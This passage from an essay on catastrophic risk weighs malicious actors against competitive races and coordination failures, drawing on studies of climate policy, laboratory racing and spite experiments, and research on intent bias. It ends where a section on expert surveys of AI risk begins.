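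The fit is weak evidence about motives. For most of the period, governments did not know or care that carbon dioxide was dangerous, so they can hardly have been free riding on each other's restraint. A model in which people learn that coal is profitable will reproduce rising emissions whether or not anyone would have preferred a joint limit. The study also treats each bloc as a single player, so it cannot represent conflict within a bloc, such as between an oil company and a flooding city. It therefore compares one kind of game with another, but does not compare free riding with distributive conflict.

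The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement will be another test of the free-riding explanation. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition* describes the vacuum of leadership, finance and ambition it leaves. Other countries would cut emissions somewhat more in response if they were purely free riding, but less if they reciprocated or drew discouraging lessons about clean energy.

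### Kemp's "agents of doom"

If organized interests inside countries explain much of the arms race and of weak climate policy, it is natural to blame those interests rather than humanity in general. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, took this position in *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 article for the BBC, and he insists that the cause is not human nature. In a line quoted by CSER, Cambridge's research center on existential risk, Kemp attributes nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all to "secretive, unchecked, power." In an interview that the Burlington Gazette published, he spoke of "large, psychopathic corporations and groups," and named the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry.

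FJehn largely agrees with the argument and supports it with figures on how concentrated emissions and nuclear weapons are. About 100 producers are responsible for the great bulk of carbon dioxide emissions, the United States, the European Union and China have produced more than half of all emissions to date, and the United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of nuclear weapons. FJehn adds that the US military could easily count as the largest single contributor to global risk because of its emissions, nuclear arsenal and work on autonomous weapons.

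The figure for nuclear weapons is about right. The two countries have roughly 87 percent of some 12,000 warheads, and seven other countries have the rest. The figure for producers needs more care. It usually attributes about 71 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to 100 producers, but this includes emissions from the fuel they sold, and most of the gas is released by customers such as drivers and power stations. Many of the 100 are also state-owned, and the list counts China's coal industry as a single producer. Not all of them are secretive corporations in Kemp's sense, and some supply electricity that a government wants to keep cheap for its voters.

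How concentrated emissions appear also depends on whether one counts producers or governments. Kemp considers 100 producers few enough to hold responsible, while Keohane and Victor consider two governments that account for a third of emissions too few to solve the problem. These views are compatible, because a small group may cause most of a harm and still be unable to end it if customers can turn to other suppliers.

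The figures show who has the power to do harm, but not whether those in charge could act differently. FJehn blames profit and competition rather than malice, and Kemp also describes these institutions as competing. If only one oil company pumped less, it would lose sales to other producers, and if only one country gave up its nuclear weapons, it could expose itself to threats. If these pressures are strong enough, "psychopathic" describes the results of an institution's incentives better than the character of the people in it.

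Replacing the people who run a company may change little. In 2021 a small investment fund that wanted ExxonMobil to prepare for a low-carbon economy persuaded shareholders to elect three new directors. Two years later ExxonMobil agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. This is a weak test, since the chief executive and most of the board stayed. But the new directors answered to the same shareholders as their predecessors, and the company sold into the same market.

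Competition is still a poor excuse for some of what such institutions do. FJehn points out that the fossil fuel industry knew about global warming for decades and financed large misinformation campaigns. No rival forced an oil company to mislead the public. *Global Climate Policy beyond the Paris Agreement* criticizes the international climate rules for paying too little attention to this kind of obstruction, after decades in which the prevailing view was that climate change is "the mother of all collective-action problems." Kemp's account includes such obstruction, which a model of trapped competitors leaves out even though it helps keep everyone else trapped.

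### Telling a trapped actor from one who defends the trap

An actor trapped by competition would be better off if everyone held back, including itself, while an actor who profits from the trap would not. The most direct evidence of which kind an institution is is its response to a credible rule that would bind its rivals equally. A company that cuts its tests only because a competitor does should welcome a law that requires both to test. A coal company has no such reason to welcome a worldwide phase-out of coal, because it would lose its business even if its competitors did too.

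Whether countries accept a limit on production also depends on how the rule is designed. Oil-exporting countries have cooperated for decades to limit production, because scarcity raises the price and they keep the money. A carbon tax also reduces production, but the proceeds go to the government that imposes it. An exporter that supports quotas but fights the tax has shown that it can cooperate with its rivals and that it objects to losing the income.

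Public statements are poor evidence of an actor's real position, because an actor can endorse a rule that it expects never to take effect. ExxonMobil had backed a carbon tax for years when, in 2021, Greenpeace activists posing as recruiters recorded one of its lobbyists saying that such a tax was not going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. The chief executive disowned the remarks. Records of lobbying, donations and private advice to legislators would show more about the company's position than either man's words. Unexpected support from an industry that stands to pay for a rule is more convincing, as when some chemical companies accepted international limits on their products before the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

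If fear of a rival is the real reason for a dangerous program, the program should shrink once the rival drops out or turns out to be weak. The Manhattan Project did not shrink when Germany gave up its bomb project, and the American missile program remained very large after the missile gap proved imaginary. Neither case proves bad faith, since officials may have had another enemy in mind or expected the old one to recover. But they then owed the public a new justification, and an institution that moves from one threat to the next without changing its plans probably has other reasons for them.

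Internal documents can show whether people looked for a way out of a competition. Serious estimates of what they would lose by delaying, approaches to rivals, or requests for regulation would be evidence that they were trapped. If an institution tried to hide the danger from people who might regulate it, exaggerate what rivals were doing, or weaken inspection, that would be evidence that it was defending the trap. Secrecy alone does not show this, since a government may hide its weapons from an enemy for sound military reasons.

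An institution can be trapped in one decision but not in another, and judging the whole institution a villain or a victim hides this difference. An oil company may have little choice about selling oil while its customers want it and its competitors have plenty, but it can choose whether to fund attacks on climate science. A general may be right that disarming alone would be dangerous and still exaggerate the enemy's strength to get a bigger budget.

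## Experiments on racing, shared danger and spite

Case histories seldom show what people would have done under different incentives, but experiments can test this by varying the incentives. Researchers have given people a rival to beat, a danger to avert together, or a chance to destroy a stranger's money. Most participants are students or online volunteers who play for a few pounds or euros. Their choices help show when people with ordinary motives cause harm and how many people want to cause it.

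### A race between two imaginary companies

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, two people played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both simultaneously chose either a safe move, which advanced their company by 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Each player earned 2 units if both were unsafe and 1 unit if both were safe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

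The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner half of whose moves were unsafe faced a risk of 30 percent. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

A race lasted nine rounds on average, so two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. The table compares this with their expected payoff if both always played unsafe, and gives the share of unsafe moves people made from the second round on.

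| Maximum risk | Expected units each, both always safe | Expected units each, both always unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so the race is a coordination failure only in the other two versions. The incentive to play unsafe against a safe rival is strong in all three. Even in the 90 percent version, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. That move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

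Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. People did play unsafe more often in the 10 percent version, which the researchers added later. But 69 percent of the players in that version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, and the difference in play was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

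The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which looked for patterns the researchers had not predicted. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. In a roughly even race, it multiplied the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). For example, a 50 percent chance of switching after a safe move by the rival would become about 65 percent after an unsafe one. The effect was weaker in the kind of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model the coefficient was 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

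The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival had not, a lead slightly increased the estimated odds of another unsafe move.

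Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how often people would have chosen the unsafe move without one. The risk also fell only on the risk-taker, since a winner's setback took nothing from the loser and there were no outsiders to hurt. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to a rival, but not whether they would endanger others to win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careless winner causes a disaster for every team. People who gamble with their own £2 might be more careful with other people's money, or less careful because others would share the loss.

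### A danger that everyone shares

Players in a collective-risk game face a common loss. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group's risk level. Ten groups played at each level.

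| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 | Expected money each if all pay €20 | Expected money each if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At 10 percent, students who kept their money could expect to do better than if everyone had paid, so the failures there were not coordination failures. At 50 percent, the two outcomes were equally good on average. All the students clearly had a reason to cooperate only at 90 percent, and half of the groups still failed, most by a small amount.

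Greed alone does not explain those failures. Suppose the other five students each pay €20. If the sixth also pays €20, that student keeps the remaining €20 for certain. Paying nothing gives only a 10 percent chance of keeping €40, or €4 on average. Paying a fair share is therefore the best choice if everyone else does, as in a stag hunt. But students have a reason to stop paying if they doubt that the others will pay enough, and to pay less if they expect the others to make up a shortfall.

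Communication can help prevent coordination failure. In a later version of the game, players who could announce their intended contributions were more likely to reach the target, even though they could break their word. Unequal starting wealth made the target harder to reach.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

In Milinski's game, everyone knew that €120 was enough. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people do not know the threshold for avoiding disaster. Players usually cooperated successfully when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range.

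An invented variation on Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the chance of losing everything after a failure is 90 percent, and the six students have each paid €20. If they know that the target is €121, one more euro saves everybody's money and is worth about €18 to each student. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anything from €80 to €160. One more euro then reduces the chance of losing everything by only about 1.1 percentage points, which is worth about 22 cents to a student with €20 left. The student who pays it had a 55 percent chance of keeping that euro, so paying it loses them 55 cents on average. The extra euro is worth €1.35 to the six students together, but the one who pays it is worse off, so uncertainty about the target has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

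This is a problem for warnings about technologies whose danger point nobody knows. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that it explains why governments agree on a goal for limiting climate change and then act as if they did not see the risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can halt together partly because they know when the risk has become too large, but real companies may disagree about when that happens. Better science could help, but perhaps only if it locates the danger point fairly precisely. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in stages and found that groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large.

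### Paying to harm a stranger

Economists look for malice by letting people destroy other people's money without gaining anything themselves. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, tested 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Participants first bet for money, and two in each group received a bonus only because their names came first in the alphabet. All four could then anonymously destroy each other's winnings, paying 2 to 25 percent of the amount destroyed. In the main sessions, 62.5 percent of participants destroyed some of another person's money, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings.

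Much of this burning was a response to unfairness. Most people burned at least as much from the richest player as from the next richest, and those who had received no extra money cared whether the others deserved theirs. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, therefore gave 40 students equal expected earnings. The students rated magazine advertisements for money in fixed pairs, and after each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's pay at no cost to themselves. They destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions when their partner could see it, and in 39.4 percent when random losses partly concealed who was responsible.

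Concealment could have had this effect only because it reduced the fear of retaliation in later rounds. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) removed that possibility by having people play only once, and made them pay to destroy money. When chance might have been to blame, 25.8 percent destroyed money, compared with 10 percent when their choices were visible, according to a review of these experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026). The difference suggests that an excuse makes it easier for people to do something they would otherwise be ashamed of.

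A larger replication did not find this difference. In *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) ran a version with 300 students in which burning was free. The students burned money at similar rates whether or not the loss could be attributed to chance, though the experiment had a 93 percent probability of detecting an effect as large as the one Abbink and Herrmann reported. A meta-analysis provides some evidence that concealment matters. In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people chose to destroy about 15 percentage points less often when bystanders could observe them. That estimate is uncertain, and being seen only by the victim had no clear effect.

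### Malice or fear of malice

Across all 95 studies, people destroyed money in about 30 percent of the cases where they could. Some did so because they were angry about unfair treatment or taking revenge, and others because they expected their partner to destroy money first, so the 30 percent is not the share of people who are malicious.

Staněk and colleagues separated these motives by also asking each student what they would do if their partner had burned the student's money, if the partner had not, and if the partner was richer but could do nothing.

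| What the student would do | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Never burn | 45.3% |
| Burn only in return for burning | 45% |
| Burn to reduce inequality | 6% |
| Burn in every situation | 1.7% |
| Choose inconsistently | 2% |

Only 8.6 percent of students burned money in the ordinary game, when they had to choose without knowing what their partner would do. The 1.7 percent who always burned were just five people, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. Some of them may also have cared more about finishing ahead than about hurting anyone.

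Those five students are closest to the malicious actor of the first explanation. The 45 percent who would burn only in return resemble states in a security dilemma, since they are dangerous only to a partner they fear. If most destruction comes from people like them, reassurance could prevent it, though it would not stop people like the five.

Fear has an even larger effect when striking first also disarms the other side. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and a player could pay to "deactivate" the other. This wiped out the victim's earnings, cut their future pay and made retaliation impossible. Jeon and Mago report that nobody did this when only one player could. When both could, the rate of destruction was 77.8 percent, and most attacks came in the first round. Pairs who got through that round peacefully were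 much less likely to attack later.

This is a small version of Bostrom's "safe first strike," and it clearly passes the replacement test, because people from the same pool were peaceful in one position and destructive in the other. It also suggests that fewer people would strike first if they were protected from attack. In another experiment that Jeon and Mago review, by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the participants attacked when either side could strike, but only 4 percent did so when the other side could not. When offered a way to block an attack, most of those who had struck first chose the defense instead.

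Some people harm others even when they have no reason to fear them. Jeon and Mago cite two other experiments in which the victim could do nothing in return, and 11 and 15.5 percent of people still destroyed money. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* reports that when people can repeatedly harm strangers for free and in secret, most either usually do it or usually do not, as one would expect if spite is partly a stable trait. Boredom may also explain some of the destruction. Müller and colleagues, whose work Jeon and Mago also describe, found that people destroyed much less when they had something else to do.

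Competition and scarcity can also make more people act maliciously. Prediger and colleagues ran a version of the game with livestock herders in southern Namibia who had similar cultures but different grazing land. Jeon and Mago report that 40 percent of herders from poor land paid to reduce another person's income, compared with 23.3 percent of those from better land. Herders from poor land were more destructive even when they expected their partner to do them no harm. A hard contest may therefore make some people hostile as well as careless, although the two areas may have differed in other ways.

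### From students to companies and states

These experiments are better evidence of what changes people's behavior than of how common a behavior is. Karakostas and colleagues found that people chose to harm others in 60 percent of decisions in "vendetta" games, where players take turns stealing from each other, but in only 14 percent in cooperation games that allow punishment. Because the figure depends so much on the rules, it cannot be used to estimate how many people would attack civilization. If 1.7 percent of students will destroy about a euro for free, that is more than 50,000 times the share of trained biologists who, by Righetti's estimate, would try to start an epidemic in a given year. The two acts differ so much in effort, cost and cruelty that we can infer almost nothing about the second from the first.

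The use of students may be a smaller problem than it appears. Karakostas and colleagues found more destructive behavior in field experiments than in laboratories, so student samples may understate how destructive people are. They also found no sign that journals favored studies with more destruction. The concern about small stakes is harder to dismiss. Jeon and Mago cite an experiment by Masclet and Rebière in which people destroyed slightly less with real money than with imaginary money, but responded to the price of destruction in much the same way. That experiment compared only stakes of nothing and a few euros. A company that could lose billions would study its choices for months, and a government that could lose a city might be far more cautious than a student with £2 at risk, or far more afraid of its rival.

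Companies and governments also decide in groups. In experiments by Bauer and colleagues with more than 10,000 people, which Jeon and Mago review, destructive choices rose from about 4 percent among individuals to 13 percent in groups where nobody could tell who was responsible. Destructive choices fell again when members could see each other's choices or had to justify them. A large organization can therefore make such choices more or less likely, depending on whether it spreads responsibility or records who approved what. Electing leaders does not necessarily help. In a version of the collective-risk game where representatives played for their groups, voters tended to elect selfish ones. Fairer players then made up most of the shortfall, so the groups still avoided the loss, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained the most.

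The most important difference from real races is that the experimenter fixes the payoffs. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, unsafe development was faster and more profitable because the experiment was designed that way. The results suggest how ordinary people behave in such a race, but not whether AI companies or nuclear powers are in one. The players also could not merge, lobby for weaker rules, mislead the public about the danger or agree to a binding limit, as powerful institutions sometimes can. A race in which the leader could propose or veto a safety rule for both sides would better test whether people who are ahead want to escape the competition or keep it going.

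## Experiments on how intent changes the harm people see

Psychologists have found that people judge the same damage to be larger when they think someone caused it on purpose. If voters and governments share this tendency, they may spend too much on stopping malicious actors and too little on dangers that come from rivalry or neglect. The experiments are fairly good evidence that people exaggerate intended harm, but much weaker evidence that societies neglect coordination failures as a result.

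### The chief executive and the river

The main evidence is *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, by the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske (2013). In their first study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut the pay of employees at a profit-sharing company. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others read that the executive had invested badly on purpose so that the employees would work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who thought the loss was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

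People may be right to rate intended harm as worse, because losing pay to a scheming boss may hurt more than losing it to bad luck. In an experiment by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, a partner chose whether a participant would receive an electric shock, and a machine sometimes reversed the choice. Discover's *Why a Punch Hurts More If Your Attacker Really Meant It* reports that participants rated the shocks their partner had chosen as more painful (3.62 on a seven-point scale) than the others (3.00), even though they always knew when a shock was coming.

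Ames and Fiske therefore also used a task with a correct answer. Fifty-five people read about a town with a water shortage, then saw the costs, such as $80 to replace medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, in quick succession on a screen and estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. Participants who read that the harm was unintended estimated $2,753 on average, which was 4 percent too low. Those who read that a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120 on average, which was 79 percent too high. Participants only had to add up the figures they had seen, so hurt feelings cannot explain this difference.

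The exaggeration persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, it also persisted when participants could enter any punitive damages separately from the sum of the damages. The separate space gave anyone who wanted to punish the man a way to do so without inflating the sum.

Accounts of the river study differ on what the comparison group read. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, describes a natural drought, while Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. If the publisher is right, the study compares harm someone caused with harm no one caused, and only studies like the one about the chief executive isolate intent. A coordination failure falls between these conditions, because people act deliberately but do not intend the harm.

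The size of the exaggeration is also uncertain. If the 55 participants were split evenly, each group had 27 or 28 people, and one guess of $30,000 would raise a group's average by nearly $1,000. *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was but set erratic dollar awards. This problem may have been smaller in the river study, because adding up a list leaves less room for extreme answers than choosing an award does.

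### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske think that people exaggerate the damage because they want to build a case against whoever caused it. In some of their studies, they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish the perpetrator. Once the analysis controlled for this desire, intent no longer predicted a higher estimate of harm. *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a summary of the research, notes that the same analysis was impossible for the river study because the comparison group had nobody to blame.

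This kind of analysis cannot show whether the wish to blame came first, since people who think the damage is greater may want to blame someone more. In a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske (2015) measured the wish to blame more directly. They used methods from animal research, which infers how much an animal wants something from what it chooses and how hard it works. People who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. In a second experiment, Ames and Fiske measured the effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going, and again found a stronger motive when the harm was intended.

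A preliminary experiment in the same paper ruled out an alternative explanation for the earlier exaggeration. The choice of tasks addressed the possibility that people recognize a deliberate wrongdoer as blameworthy but feel no urge to act. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that intent makes people want to blame. The claim that this wish inflates their estimates of damage still depends mainly on the statistical analysis from 2013.

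### Whether other researchers find the same

Several later studies had similar results, although no other team seems to have directly replicated the river task. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) tested 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training. Participants read stories in which one person harmed another deliberately or by accident, and rated how harmful the action was from 1 to 9. All three groups gave higher ratings to deliberate harm, although the injuries covered the same range in both kinds of story.

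Baez and colleagues conclude that legal expertise can weaken some biases. Gruesome descriptions made untrained people judge an act more wrong but had no clear effect on the judges and attorneys. But expertise did not reduce the effect of intent on perceived harm. The legal professionals rated deliberate harm about as high as everyone else did and accidental harm lower, so the difference between their two ratings was larger. The study also had no correct answer comparable to the $2,862, and some participants may reasonably have counted a bad intention as part of the harm.

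*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* reports that intent also changed perceived harm in a very different setting. Bad intentions raised the average harm rating from 2.99 in the control condition to 4.49, and good intentions lowered it to 2.32.

In *Effects of liability information, severity of injury, and attitudes toward vengeance*, 311 mock jurors read about a person injured in a car accident, and half of them also read irrelevant information about liability. The two groups awarded similar compensation. Because the injury was accidental, the study tested the effect of information about fault, not the effect of malice.

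Replications of related findings suggest that the effects are real but that early studies may overstate them. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* confirmed that people judge harm less wrong when it is accidental. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people judged an action more leniently if the harm was a by-product. Their two replications, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and one with 314 Americans online, found effects about two thirds as large as the original.

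### Whether exaggerating malice means neglecting everything else

Ames and Fiske suggest that their findings might help explain why policymakers devote so many resources to murder and terrorism when some of the money could do more good against global warming or malnutrition. But their participants estimated unintended damage almost correctly and exaggerated intended damage. This exaggeration leads to neglect of unintended harm only if the two kinds of harm compete for the same money or attention.

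Suppose a government faces two equally damaging dangers, one intended and one not, and divides a fixed budget in proportion to how large they seem. If the ratio from the river study carries over, the intended danger gets 65 percent of the budget and the unintended one gets 35 percent. That is a serious distortion, but it would not explain spending ten or a hundred times as much on one danger as on the other. Governments should also consider how much harm each dollar prevents, which they can't tell from the size of a danger.

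The ratio may not apply to catastrophes. Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, found that intent predicted blame more strongly when the outcome was minor than when it was severe. They measured blame, not estimates of damage, but if people exaggerate harm because they want to blame someone, intent might distort their judgments of a disaster less than their judgments of a small loss.

People also often see intent where an economist would see incentives. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable program knowing it will harm the environment, and says he does not care about the harm. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, few said he helped it intentionally. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports strong evidence that people judge groups in the same lopsided way.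 In *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, many people were willing to hold someone who knowingly put others at risk just as responsible as someone who meant to harm them.

A company that knowingly cuts its safety tests to keep up with a rival could therefore easily look like a culprit. The public would notice the danger but might misunderstand its cause, and demand that the company fire an executive whose successor would face the same pressure. If the bias toward malice did determine priorities, however, experts might rank deliberate misuse above racing among AI risks.

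### American reactions to terrorism and climate change

The best-known comparison from outside the laboratory is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). Sunstein observed that the United States had responded aggressively to terrorism and done very little about climate change. The Iraq war alone had already cost the country more than it would have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol.

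Sunstein argues that Americans roughly weigh costs against benefits, but that several psychological tendencies affect the result. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and they give too little weight to the future. They also respond to outrage, and a visible culprit matters most for this tendency. Strong emotion also makes them neglect probability, as Sunstein (2003) described in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*. The comparison cannot separate the effect of outrage from the effects of the other tendencies.

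The two dangers differ in many ways besides intent. Sunstein's newspaper column *Why the apathy on climate change?* lists several, including the gradual pace of warming, doubts about the science, economic self-interest and the difficulty of reaching an international agreement. Sunstein also told The Real News that many Americans thought the worst effects would come far in the future and mostly threaten people in places like Africa or India.

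The cost comparison also has problems. It sets the war's actual cost against the treaty's expected cost, and few of the war's supporters in 2003 expected it to cost so much. The war also had aims besides preventing terrorism. Most importantly, the incentive to free ride applies to cutting emissions but hardly at all to preventing an attack on an American city, so Americans who judged both dangers perfectly might still spend less on the climate.

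Changes in opinion over time suggest that recent events strongly affect how people see a threat. In a poll described in Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009), almost half of Americans in 2001 strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if this intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 the share had fallen to 30 percent. Terrorists were no less malicious by then, but two years had passed since the September 11 attacks.

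People also respond strongly to some dangers that nobody intends. Sunstein notes that the public cared more readily about the ozone layer than about the climate because it feared a huge rise in skin cancer. In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses to slow the coronavirus, though few believed anyone was spreading it on purpose. *The Effects of Climate Change Information on Charitable Giving* (Ellis, Fooks and colleagues) asked 251 adults to contribute to protecting water quality. Messages about climate change or decaying infrastructure raised more money than messages about extreme weather. People cause both climate change and decaying infrastructure without meaning any harm, so a human cause may be enough to motivate donors. Donors may also have thought these problems were easier to fix.

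The evidence therefore does not show that societies neglect coordination failures because nobody intends them. A danger probably gets some extra attention when it has a culprit, but how sudden it is, how close it seems and who would pay to reduce it could easily matter more.

### When intent is a good reason to do more

If people respond more strongly to malice than to an equally damaging accident, they may be right to, because a person's intent is evidence of what they will do later. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, explains that people use intentions, desires and motives to judge character, which helps them predict how someone will behave in other situations. In one study it describes, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither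 request wrong. Presumably they learned more from the request for the table about what else he might do.

A malicious actor can also adapt to defenses. Suppose a city has ten pumping stations, and one breaks down at random each year. Protecting five of them halves the expected damage. If a saboteur instead attacks one station each year and can see which ones are protected, protecting five achieves nothing, because the saboteur will attack one of the others. Past damage is the same in both cases, but the city has good reason to spend more on stopping the saboteur. An arrest would also end the attacks and might deter others.

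This argument justifies a stronger response, but $5,120 is still a wrong answer to the river task, because participants had to add up losses that had already occurred. A sensible fear of what the man might do next should not have changed the sum. Officials who exaggerate past damage and then add a margin for future attacks may count the same concern twice. Overreaction is especially harmful against terrorists, who, as Sunstein observes, seem to know that strong emotion makes people ignore probability and use this to create fear out of proportion to the danger.

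The argument also gives much more reason to rank malice above droughts than to rank it above coordination failures. Competitive pressure can defeat a partial defense, just as a saboteur can. If a regulator bans one way of saving time on safety tests, companies will look for another, and closing one careless company leaves the incentives in place. But a company under pressure will usually accept a safer method if it is just as fast and cheap, while a saboteur will reject it because it is safer.

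### When blaming the system excuses people

The opposite mistake is to treat a harm as the product of a system and overlook people who could have acted differently. Kemp warns of this mistake when arguing that blaming humanity in general protects the powerful. Experiments suggest several ways this mistake could arise.

People feel less responsible when others could act in their place. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. If five listeners each had an independent 31 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, almost the same as for one listener. Diffused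 responsibility may therefore matter little when one helper is enough. It is much more dangerous when avoiding harm requires everyone to hold back, as when several companies are each tempted to cut their safety tests.

Observers, too, assign less blame when responsibility is spread out. Bauman, Tost and Ong (2016) found in five studies that people were less inclined to punish junior members of an organization for misconduct that copied their superiors. This held only when both people belonged to the same organization and their misconduct was very similar. So an engineer who followed an executive's example might get more sympathy than an executive who says that a competitor did the same, although the studies did not test competing companies.

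Ziano and colleagues found that people judge by-products leniently, which may help companies whose harm is a side effect of seeking profit. Companies may also benefit from using intermediaries. Scientific American's *But I didn't mean it!* describes research in which people blamed a drug company less for raising the price of an important medicine through another company than for doing so directly. These findings don't necessarily contradict Knobe's, because the comparisons are different. People may readily call a harmful side effect intentional and still judge it less harshly than harm someone inflicts directly.

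*Multiple killers face lower penalties*, from the British labor federation TUC, describes an analysis of 136 jury cases from 2000 to 2009 in which companies had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mold. Companies that harmed more people paid significantly lower punitive damages. Jurors may feel less empathy for a crowd than for one victim, but the cases with many victims may also have involved bigger companies with better lawyers and more room to deny responsibility.

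A recognizable chief executive can make the public more satisfied with a company's punishment. *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* contrasts two fines. Toyota paid $1.2 billion for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, and people demanded tougher sanctions. The drug company Valeant paid the equivalent of $143 million for price gouging, about an eighth as much, and people seemed more content, possibly because its chief executive was more visible. Two cases are weak evidence, but they illustrate why public satisfaction with a penalty is a poor measure of whether it will change a company's behavior.

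The weight people give to intent also depends on who is judging. In a doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Yonas found that when the wrongdoer and victim were of different races, White participants gave more weight to intent than Black participants did, and punished the harm less. The difference did not appear when the wrongdoer and victim were of the same race. The dissertation suggests that people may reason differently about wrongdoers from their own group. If the same applies to professions, people who work in an industry may be too ready to accept that a colleague meant well and had no choice.

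People can blame someone who acted without malice. The review *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains that people blame someone for unforeseen harm if that person could or should have foreseen it. Explaining harm by incentives therefore need not excuse anyone.

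## What expert surveys, risk lists and safety plans single out

In a 2025 survey, specialists in AI risk rated competition between developers as severe a risk as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. But when they chose the risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first and competition was not among the top five. Published lists of AI risks also include weapons and cyberattacks about three times as often as competition.

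### How experts rated the two dangers

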